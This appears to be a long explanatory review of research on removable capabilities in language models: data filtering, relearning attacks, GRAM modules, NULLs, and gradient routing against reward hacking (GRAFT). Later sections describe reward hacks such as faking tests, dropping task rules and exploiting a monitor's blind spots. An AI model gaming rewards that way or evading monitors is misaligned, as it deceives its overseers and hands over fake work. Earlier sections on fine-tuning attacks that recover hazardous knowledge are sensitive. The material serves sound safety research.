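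SGTM has no step designed to do this, so missing knowledge is the more natural explanation for its results. A developer would still want to try several kinds of attack. Rathi and Radford chose, for each model, the learning rate that let it catch up fastest. O'Brien and colleagues ran some attacks on all the weights and others on small sets of added weights, and warn that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

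### Attackers with more data

A determined attacker can keep training the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models whose protections were added after training. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers admit that this "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

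O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be harder to get than computing power. They fine-tuned on the papers behind WMDP, a public benchmark of questions related to dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The benchmark cost over $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material might take even more expertise. But the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of research, so some of that money went into choosing papers and writing questions that an attacker might not need. They say that the relation between the effort of collecting data and the success of an attack is not well understood.

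Larger models may also be easier to retrain. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover the missing medical knowledge. This share fell with model size for every method, most steeply for RMU.

These attacks require access to the weights, so users can't run them if a company keeps its model on its own servers and doesn't offer fine-tuning. For that company, a relearning test is mainly evidence about whether the model could produce the hazardous material if someone got past its other safeguards.

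### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Deleting knowledge from a model does not stop it from using the same information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers on hazardous biology and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were ones that an expert could answer from memory but an untrained person could answer easily only with the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

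Circuit breaking did better here, because scrambling a model's processing of hazardous text also makes it worse at using such text in a prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore gave some protection against both problems. But no combination worked against an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then put the abstract in the prompt.

Supporters of both filtering and SGTM reply that removal should be one layer of defence among several. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for the right paper could read it without the model's help, so the model adds less to the danger. That argument is persuasive when an abstract states the answer, but less so when a capable model could read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan, which their test did not measure. A company that runs its own model could at least watch for hazardous text in prompts, but nobody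 can do that for a model that an attacker has downloaded.

The weakness could even be useful to such a company. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users, such as medical researchers, a model connected to a database of the missing knowledge, while everyone else uses the same model without the database.

### Loss as a measure of danger

SGTM's results on Wikipedia all measure loss. A model can predict biology articles poorly and still know the few facts that matter for a weapon, or predict the articles well without being able to help anyone build one. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. They also note that the forget data made up nearly 4% of their training set, probably far more than hazardous text would in practice.

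The relearning test is their best evidence that the model lost more than the vocabulary of biology, since a model that had lost only vocabulary would probably have recovered quickly. Testing the model on questions would give stronger evidence. In their experiments on filtering, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer questions because they thought that loss alone might make their method look more effective than it was. Loss masking works directly on the prediction of medical tokens, so it nearly guarantees a high loss on those tokens.

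Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing would score 25%. They discarded the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. On these, the filtered models scored between 34% and 37%, against 43% for the unfiltered model. They suspect that tricks for answering multiple-choice questions still explain some of the remaining score. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored about chance. These tests measure only knowledge of facts, and making a biological weapon would also take planning and laboratory skill.

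## Switching capabilities on and off in one model

Some people have good reasons to want the knowledge that a developer would delete. A laboratory that designs vaccines needs a model that knows a lot of virology, while most other users do not. A developer who keeps the virology module could vet the laboratory, switch the module on for it, and leave the module off for everyone else.

AI companies already train models to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers to screen prompts and answers, but neither method removes the underlying knowledge from the model. Companies also vet some users, normally to decide which model each customer can use. Roland and colleagues object that this gives a customer either every capability or a generally weaker model, and they would rather control access to each capability separately. Filtering the training data could also do this, but a company would have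 to train a separate model for each combination of capabilities it wanted to offer.

### A shared core with small modules

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method for getting all of those combinations from one training run. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. GRAM adds several smaller MLPs to every MLP layer of a transformer, one for each restricted domain:

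$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core MLP, which is always on, and each other E is a module. The switch m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code, the laboratory's switches would be 1, 0, 0, 0 and the public's would all be 0. The core also includes the attention heads and all other weights outside the modules.

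Every batch of training data has a label. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only with a probability called the auxiliary spread. Learning from some virology batches lets the core pick up anything useful they contain about statistics or scientific writing, but if it learned from all of them, more of the virology would end up outside the module.

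The core learns from every batch of general text. With a probability called core robustness, the program also switches on one randomly chosen module, which learns from the same batch. This prepares the core to work both with and without modules.

SGTM, the method of Shilov and colleagues, roughly corresponds to setting both probabilities to zero. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies GRAM by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on restricted text. But in the main experiment, those weights learned from about half of the restricted batches.

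### Experts and adapters

GRAM resembles a mixture-of-experts model, and Roland and colleagues called it a gradient-routed mixture-of-experts in an early abstract. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model has a router that learns to pick whichever experts improve the prediction, so nothing makes one expert responsible for virology. GRAM has no router, so the labels determine which module is used during training, and the operator chooses afterwards.

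GRAM's closest rival uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 6,400 rows and 1,600 columns has 10.24 million weights. If B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, together they have about 1.02 million weights, a tenth as many. Removing BA restores the original matrix exactly.

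To control access with LoRA, a developer first trains a core model on data that excludes the restricted domains, then freezes it. The developer then trains one adapter for each domain on a mixture of that domain's data and general text. This amounts to filtering the data and adding the knowledge back afterwards, whereas GRAM includes the restricted data throughout training.

In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues also built GRAM's modules from LoRA adapters and replaced the rival method's adapters with small MLPs. Neither swap changed the results much, so the difference between the methods comes from how the modules are trained rather than from their architecture.

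### The compute ratio

A given increase in loss may mean a lot for Lisp code and little for virology papers. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into training compute, much as Shilov and colleagues did for Wikipedia. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and fit a curve to its loss after s steps:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Reading the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline would have reached any particular loss. The compute ratio of another model is

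$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the baseline})}$$

Suppose s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1 for virology, and the baseline finishes training with a loss of 2.50. If another model has a loss of 2.68 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is (2.50/2.68)¹⁰, or about 0.50. This means it predicts virology papers about as well as the baseline did halfway through training. A ratio above 1 means a model does better than the finished baseline.

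In this example, a 7% increase in loss is enough to halve the ratio, because loss falls very slowly late in training. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean half the knowledge is gone.

### Switching off story topics

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM by training a 26-million-parameter model on two million synthetic children's stories, each with one of 48 topics. They gave modules to the first four topics alphabetically, which were deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They also trained five filtered models for comparison, one on the other 44 topics alone and four on those 44 plus one of the four restricted topics.

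GRAM matched the filtered models on each topic. The table shows the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues report for GRAM with all its modules off, next to those for the model trained without any of the four topics.

| Stories | Filtered model | GRAM, modules off |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |
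| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The two methods also match on topics where filtering has little effect. For example, a model can learn most of what it needs for stories about a bygone era from other stories, so neither method makes it much worse at them.

The samples show the effect of the switch more directly. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside. In GRAM's continuation, he met a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and found tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

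DEMix, which gives each domain its own expert but has no large shared MLP, scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Its experts for the rare topics had to learn basic English from very few stories.

The researchers also varied GRAM's two probabilities. Raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and the ratio for restricted topics with their modules on from 0.88 to 1.04. But it also increased the ratio for switched-off topics from 0.69 to 0.89. Even at a spread of 1, where the core learned from every restricted story, switching off a topic's module lowered the ratio from 1.04 to 0.89, so the modules had taken up part of the learning even though nothing shielded the core from the restricted stories.

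With core robustness at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never trained on general stories. In the middle of the range, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, the core always trained with a module on, and its score without one dropped to 0.79.

### Four dual-use domains

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data were 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted domains, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a specialized or private codebase. The general scientific papers had the same format as the restricted ones, so that a model could not score well on virology just by learning how papers look.

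Roland and colleagues tested five capability profiles: general knowledge alone, and general knowledge plus one of the four domains. The table shows compute ratios averaged over these profiles. The last column gives the ratio on switched-off domains after an attacker fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens from each.

| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
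|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five training runs) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt is a post-hoc unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens when it reads forbidden text. It seemed the best at removing the unwanted capability until the attacker fine-tuned the model, which restored most of what had apparently been removed.

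LoRA matched GRAM in this setting and was slightly better at removing domains, both before and after the attack. These differences were larger than the error ranges. LoRA used the same training compute as GRAM and about as many extra parameters. Roland and colleagues caution that small restricted datasets and a single pass through the data favour LoRA, and that its adapters might be too small to hold the knowledge in a longer training run, but they have not tested this.

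GRAM outperformed filtering on the domains it kept, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers sampled restricted data at three or four times its share of the dataset when training GRAM.

The averages also combine domains with very different results. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. This means that without its cybersecurity module, the model still predicted security papers as well as the baseline did three-quarters of the way through training. A model learns almost no Lisp from general text but a lot about computer security. LoRA's ratio for cybersecurity was 0.72, so the high ratio is due more to the overlap between that domain and the general data than to GRAM.

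### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, this time reporting only the profile with virology on and the other three domains off. They increased the data along with the number of parameters, up to 99 billion tokens of general text.

GRAM's ratio on the switched-off domains fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and filtering's fell from 0.67 to 0.42. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger models also learn the details of a field, which only the restricted papers contain, so lacking that knowledge hurts larger models more.

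After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio fell even more steeply with model size, from 1.09 to 0.45. But the attack also became much weaker relative to the original training, because the attacker had half a million tokens at every size. That was about a fifth of each domain's training data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest.

Larger models also remain better at the missing domains in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. A ratio of 0.42 means the largest model performs as well on those domains as a 5-billion-parameter baseline that is 42% of the way through its training. By that point, the baseline has used about 16 times as much computation as the 800-million-parameter baseline used in all of its training.

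One result in this series is misleading. With its module on, the largest GRAM model had a ratio of 1.51 on virology, up from 1.02 at 2 billion parameters, as if it had trained on virology for about 1.5 times as long as the baseline. Roland and colleagues attribute the jump to a change in their training program, which splits each large batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the pieces of a batch shared one routing decision. This weakened the modules' learning, and the researchers compensated with the extra restricted data. For the largest model, they fixed the weakness by letting the routing differ between pieces, but they kept the extra data.

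A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without any extra data, the new program raised the ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 for the domains the model kept and barely changed it for the removed ones. The 1.51 is therefore not evidence that modules learn better than ordinary networks at scale. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

### Where GRAM and LoRA differ

Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, but GRAM never trains with more than one module on. Roland and colleagues switched on all four at once to see whether they would work together.

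| | General text | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, virology module only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GRAM, all four modules | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, virology adapter only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, all four adapters | 0.76 | 0.78 |

GRAM lost a little, LoRA lost much more, and the researchers don't know why, though GRAM's core is sometimes trained with an unneeded module switched on at random during general text, while LoRA's core is frozen before its adapters are added. They report no results for combinations of two or three modules, which most customers with several needs would want.

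The methods also differ when labels are missing. For models with 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM trained on it with the core and every module switched on, so the relevant module could still learn from an unlabelled virology paper.

The best reason to prefer GRAM is its performance with all the modules off. Its ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, while its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

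But the attack narrowed the gap considerably. After fine-tuning, Roland and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.76 for GRAM, 0.85 for filtering and 0.86 for LoRA, so some of what GRAM seemed to have removed must have been easy to recover. The missing labels were also random, and the team still wants to study errors that follow a pattern.

### A switch for every article

GRAM needs separate weights for each domain, which would be impractical for millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), a concurrent paper, introduces models called NULLs, in which documents share their removable neurons. The design extends *Memorization Sinks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers.

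Each MLP in the Wikipedia model has 500 backbone neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 other neurons, called sinks. An article's title seeds a random number generator that picks 100 sinks, and only those sinks are on when the model trains on that article. Two articles share just over one sink per layer on average. The model has a billion parameters and covers about 6 million articles.

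NULLs don't mask gradients, so every article updates the backbone. Ghosal and colleagues argue that facts found in only one article still collect in that article's sinks, because updates from other articles disturb the sinks much less than the backbone. This absorption then keeps the backbone from learning those facts. Facts that many articles repeat collect in the backbone instead.

To remove an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar remaining article instead. The model lost most of the facts that only the removed article contained, but kept those that also appeared in other articles. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same way.

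The researchers also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as a single source. With the books' sinks off, the model resembled one that had never been trained on the books, even when the researchers searched for adversarial prompts or fine-tuned it on passages from the books. On four general benchmarks, NULLs did as well as an ordinary transformer.

NULLs suit a publisher who wants one article removed, but they are less suited to removing hazardous knowledge, which many documents repeat. A developer would have to define the whole subject as one source before training, because the method can't handle requests that cut across its sources. Roland and colleagues point out that GRAM, unlike NULLs, also limits how much restricted data can change the shared weights.

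NULLs are also poorly suited to models with public weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows an article's title can regenerate its mask and switch its sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a developer could set those sinks to zero permanently, but they tested only the reversible switch. Each sink is shared by about 75,000 articles, and permanently deleting 55 articles would erase about half of the sinks.

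### Uses for removable capabilities

The most natural use is tiered access, where different users get different capabilities. The forum essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists 16 categories of knowledge that a developer might want to control, including how the company tests and monitors its models. Filtering would take 65,536 training runs to cover every combination, and gradient routing would take one. But no company needs that many versions of a model. For three or four versions, gradient routing reduces the number of training runs by a factor of three or four, and LoRA offers the same reduction.

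A module's weight can also take values between 0 and 1. When Roland and colleagues gradually increased one module's weight, the matching capability rose smoothly and performance on general text stayed flat. The forum essay proposes using this kind of adjustment for monitoring, though nobody has tried that with GRAM. If a model behaved differently after its knowledge of safety tests was turned down, that might show it had been changing its behavior for the tests.

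*Selective modularity* suggests having several copies of a model work on a task together, each with different modules. An overseer would then know what each copy could not do, which should make the messages between copies easier to check. The agenda leaves open whether the copies would still be competent enough to be useful.

Tiered access keeps restricted knowledge from unauthorized users, but it doesn't protect against theft of the weights. The company has to keep every module on its servers, so anyone who stole the complete set would get the restricted knowledge too.

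A company could also publish the core and keep the modules private, which is one of the uses Roland and colleagues propose. But an attacker with the public weights could fine-tune on far more than half a million tokens, and they expect this would partly recover the removed capabilities. With good labels, filtering looks safer. The developer could publish a core that never saw the labelled data and keep LoRA adapters for trusted customers. GRAM becomes attractive when the labels are poor, but the test with half the labels missing is the only direct evidence of how it performs under those conditions.

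An attacker can get around either kind of removal by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. A reader of a forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Part of the reply was that an attacker would at least have to pay for the model to read a great deal of virology. That defence weakens as models get better at learning from a few pages.

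### Evidence that a model lacks a capability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Some rely on the system's inability to cause the harm even if it tried. *Selective modularity* suggests that removable modules might support such arguments. Insurers could then charge less for models without dangerous capabilities, and countries could check that others had removed capabilities for weapons development.

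All of this depends on being able to test whether a capability is absent, and the usual test is how easily fine-tuning brings it back. According to the agenda, this test assumes that if some untested prompt would make a model behave dangerously, a small change to the model's weights would make it do so on a prompt the testers can try. If this holds and a thorough search finds no such change, then no dangerous prompt exists. Nobody has shown that real networks satisfy this assumption, and the agenda notes that people can construct networks that violate it.

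GRAM's results don't yet establish that a model can't do dangerous tasks. The compute ratio compares a model with a baseline of the same size, but an insurer or inspector would want to know whether the model can help someone build a weapon. A ratio of 0.76 on cybersecurity papers doesn't show that a model can't write an exploit. The lower ratios in other domains don't show inability either, because the published tests measure only how well models predict text.

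No one has tested GRAM on a model that follows instructions. Roland and colleagues don't know whether training after pre-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. The core might come to rely on the modules if developers left them all on during this training, but if developers turned them off, the modules might not work with the changed core. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same problem open for NULLs.

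The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, and nobody has tried the method at the scale of the leading commercial models or in a company's production training. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

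## Isolating unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning

The experiments on virology, Spanish and alien encounters all started from text that people could label by subject. Unwanted behaviour that a model learns during reinforcement learning is harder to label, because the model produces the examples itself and may misbehave in ways its developers don't recognize. Researchers have tried gradient routing here too, letting the model learn the behaviour but confining it to a module that they then delete.

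### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A policy is the model's way of choosing actions, and a trajectory is the record of one attempt. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend, for example by overwriting the tests that decide the reward. Ward and colleagues note that developers' reports on recent leading models describe reward hacking. They also cite OpenAI's report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as evidence that reward hacking has already caused real-world incidents.

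*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the developers want, from the proxy reward they train on. Suppose both rewards are 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a failure, but cheating earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A model that honestly solves half of its problems and fails the rest averages 0.5 on both. If it switches to honestly solving 40% and cheating on the rest, its average proxy reward rises to 1 and its average true reward falls to 0.4.

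Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They showed that when a policy can mix its actions in any proportions, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a model can't learn anything from a constant proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward at first, but the correlation breaks down as training pushes the proxy higher. To prevent this, they keep the policy close to the one it started from.

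### Penalties and their blind spots

A more direct remedy is to punish cheating. A monitor, which can be a simple program or another language model, checks each trajectory, and the developers subtract a penalty whenever it flags one. If a hack earns R, the penalty is P, and the monitor catches the hack with probability q, the average reward for the hack is

$$R - qP$$

With R = 1, P = 1 and q = 0.9, the hack still earns 0.1 on average, more than the 0 for an honest failure. Raising the penalty to 2 lowers the average to −0.8. A larger penalty can therefore make up for random misses. But if the monitor never catches a particular kind of hack, q is 0 for that kind, and no penalty lowers its average reward.

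Ward and colleagues built a small example of such a blind spot. A model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and gets 1 point for the right answer. Because of a flaw in the reward, it also gets 0.1 for each different intensifier it uses from "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags the last three but misses "indeed". A penalty of 2 cuts the reward for "A banana is actually yellow" from 1.1 to −0.9, but "A banana is indeed yellow" still gets 1.1, compared with 1 for "A banana is yellow". In this environment, penalties trained the model to say "indeed" consistently.

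Penalties can thus push a model toward misbehaviour that nobody sees, which is the danger that the cheating students illustrate in *Selective modularity*.

Penalties don't always fail in this way. *Steering RL Training* (2025) reports tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a programming environment. Without intervention, the trained model cheated on about 79% of test problems. A penalty based on a probe lowered the rate to 0%, although the probe was right only 80% of the time. Even a language model judge with an accuracy of about 50% gave some protection, because it caught most of the cheating. But it also flagged a lot of honest work, and the trained model learned less programming. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, the source of the vampire vector, later adapted the same environment.

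In these tests, the penalty was equal to the reward for a correct answer. With a monitor that made random mistakes 10% of the time, one of the three runs ended in heavy cheating, apparently because the penalty was too small to outweigh the reward from hacks the monitor missed. There were also signs, though from only a handful of runs, that models exploited the monitor. In runs where cheating broke out, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of them, the answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at checking long answers.

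Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, and they did not measure how common such cases are.

### Two squares on a grid

*Gradient Routing* first demonstrated the alternative in 2024. In its experiment, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid with two special squares, Diamond and Ghost, in random positions. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has taken 32 steps. The researchers want the agent to go to Diamond and avoid Ghost, but they often can't tell which one it reached.

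At the start of each episode, each square is randomly and independently assigned to be under oversight or not. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the reward reflects only that it reached something. But the agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave well only on those squares. Cloud and colleagues argue that no reward function can specify the behaviour they want in this situation.

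Their network had two experts and a gate, which mixed the experts' outputs:

$$\text{output} = \Gamma\,E_{\text{Diamond}} + (1-\Gamma)\,E_{\text{Ghost}}$$

The gate chose a value of Γ between 0 and 1 for each position. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either square. When the researchers knew which square it had reached, they let the episode update only the matching expert, and an extra loss term trained the gate to favour that expert. Other episodes updated the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set Γ to 1, which switched off the Ghost expert. The labels showing which square the agent had reached never affected the reward, but they changed the loss through the gate, so the supervision wasn't purely mechanistic.

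Cloud and colleagues compared the routed agent with one that lost a point for reaching Ghost under oversight and gained a point for reaching Diamond, or for reaching Ghost without oversight. It learned to avoid Ghost under oversight but to go there without oversight whenever Ghost was closer than Diamond. Another agent trained only on episodes with a known outcome. Those episodes were not a random sample, and below 40% oversight this agent never learned the right behaviour, however long it trained. The routed agent did about as well at 5% oversight as these two did at 30%.

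Another agent could see every outcome but trained on only a random share of the episodes. At 10% oversight, it needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent, but eventually earned about 0.2 more reward per episode. The routed agent almost never made Ghost its destination, but it would walk onto Ghost if that square lay on the shortest path to Diamond.

Both the masks and the gate were necessary. Without the gate, the experts specialized early in training, but on average the specialization faded. Without the masks, they did not specialize reliably.

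### How GRAFT works

The grid network had only 273,000 parameters. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues applied the idea to language models with Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT). Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who had worked on the original method, advised the project.

The researchers freeze an existing language model and add two small adapters to the MLP in every block. The retain adapter is for wanted behaviour and the forget adapter is for reward hacks. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each adapter has 64 neurons per block, and the two together add about 0.7% to the parameters. Each training step then has four parts:

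1. With both adapters on, the model attempts a batch of target tasks and gets the usual reward.
2. The monitor flags some of the trajectories.
3. Each unflagged trajectory updates both adapters. Each flagged one updates only the forget adapter, with its gradient doubled.
4. With the forget adapter off, the model attempts tasks in an anchor environment, which resembles the target environment but offers no way to cheat. These attempts update only the retain adapter.

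After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

The doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't get. Without it, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a weak penalty. The researchers had to change the optimizer, the part of the training program that sets the size of each update, because it would otherwise have rescaled the gradients and cancelled the doubling.

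GRAFT uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model answers each prompt several times, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. GRAFT takes the average over unflagged answers only. Hacks tend to get higher rewards than honest answers, so including them in the average would make the updates to the retain adapter negative on average.

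Suppose the model gives four answers to the question about the banana. The last three columns of the table show how far each reward is above or below the average under each method. GRPO then divides these numbers by the spread of the group's rewards, which doesn't change their signs.

| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Ordinary training | Penalty of 2 | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow | 1.0 | No | 0.175 | 1.175 | −0.05 |
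| A banana is actually yellow | 1.1 | Yes | 0.275 | −0.725 | 0.05 (forget adapter only) |
| A banana is indeed yellow | 1.1 | No | 0.275 | 1.275 | 0.05 |
| A banana is actually green | 0.1 | Yes | −0.725 | −1.725 | −0.95 (forget adapter only) |

With the penalty, "indeed" gets the strongest encouragement in the group. GRAFT encourages it much less but still favours it over the honest answer, and both updates reach the retain adapter. The masks alone therefore can't stop the retain adapter from learning to say "indeed". GRAFT works only if such answers are rare or the retain adapter learns little from them.

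LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than MLP adapters did. If two adapters add to the same matrix, as in W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, any unflagged trajectory produces the same gradient for Δ₁ as for Δ₂, so both learn the same thing from it. LoRA restricts the rank of Δ₁ and Δ₂ but still comes close to this case. Each MLP adapter has its own neurons, so two of them can learn different things.

### Cheating at Countdown

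Ward and colleagues ran their largest reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen3-8B, using the number game Countdown. For example, the model has to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, and can answer 44 + 19 + 35. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the code that tests it. It gets the full reward if the solution passes the test in the returned file.

The model can cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or replacing the problem with an easier one. The monitor catches every fake test but misses the other two hacks. Beforehand, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model to sometimes try all three, after which it cheated in 4.7% of its attempts.

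Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to fake the test most of the time, and in two of the three runs its real ability at the game collapsed. With a penalty, it stopped faking tests but removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer choosing among the ordinary methods by looking only at rewards and flagged hacks would pick a penalized model that cheated 28% of the time.

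Two other baselines encourage cheating during training and then remove the encouragement, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn to cheat without it. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction, such as one that allows the model to rewrite the test. Preventative steering adds a vector for cheating to the model's internal activity. Both methods reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and they left the model worse at the game than GRAFT did.

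With both adapters on, the GRAFT model faked the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in 1.6%, less than before training. On a version of the game that made cheating impossible, its solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, although an appendix table lists the gain as 19.

To check whether routing was responsible, the researchers let every trajectory update both adapters and then deleted the forget adapter as usual. This model was as good at the game but cheated about 22% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from the masks.

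The anchor environment, a set of LeetCode programming problems, contributed little here. Training on those problems alone did not teach the model to cheat, but it only slightly improved its play. GRAFT solved 77.8% of problems and cheated in 0.4% of attempts without the anchor, and solved 79.2% and cheated in 1.6% with it. The researchers suspect that the anchor would matter more in longer training runs.

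GRAFT's advantage also depended on how often the model could cheat. When the researchers closed the loopholes in half of the prompts, all the methods played the game about equally well, and inoculation prompting prevented cheating as well as GRAFT did.

### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six toy environments. In each one, cheating earns no reward on half of the prompts.

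| Task | Hack | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repetitions with other words in between |
| Add two numbers | Using intensifiers | Intensifiers other than "indeed" |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other marks between the numbers |
| Answer questions about objects | Using intensifiers | "Indeed" on its own |
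| Answer questions about cities | Using intensifiers | Intensifiers other than "indeed" |
| Answer questions from a boss or a student | Using flattering words | Flattery without the word "beautiful" |

Penalties and filtering removed the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT reduced both kinds more than any other method and still improved the model's average task performance, though often by less than penalties did. When monitors caught only a half, a quarter or a tenth of the detectable hacks, GRAFT led to less cheating than penalties at every level.

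The researchers had trouble designing a separate anchor environment for such a weak model, so in these runs they trained the retain adapter on the target tasks and subtracted a 2-point penalty from the reward for each flagged answer. These anchor steps supplied 128 of the 640 trajectories in each batch. GRAFT's principle of leaving the reward alone therefore applies to the Countdown experiment, but not to a fifth of the training data here.

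Still, the penalty can't directly explain the lack of undetectable hacks, because the monitor misses them in the anchor steps too. When the researchers left out the anchor steps, average hack rates stayed about as low, but task performance fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the starting model's level in a third. The anchor steps seem to matter mainly for keeping the retain adapter usable by itself. The low hack rates in the two worst environments are weak evidence, because a model that can't do the task may also be unable to cheat.

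In another test, the researchers used the prompts without loopholes as the anchor and dropped the penalty. GRAFT again eliminated cheating, even with 16 ordinary trajectories for every anchor trajectory. But training on the anchor prompts alone often made the model better at the tasks too, so this test doesn't show how much the model learned from the prompts with loopholes.

GRAFT failed completely in a harder version of the sorting task. The researchers removed an instruction that had made it easy to recognize the prompts where copying got no reward, and the model began copying the list every time. Because it never tried to sort, training had no good attempts to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it discouraged copying.

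### Learning from recorded solutions

Ward and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate leading models' solutions to programming tasks, rather than training it by reinforcement learning. Half of the solutions involved cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of that half. They then gave the model 99 new tasks, both with and without a prompt telling it to look for ways to cheat.

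With the prompt, the GRAFT model never cheated. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks, and a model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

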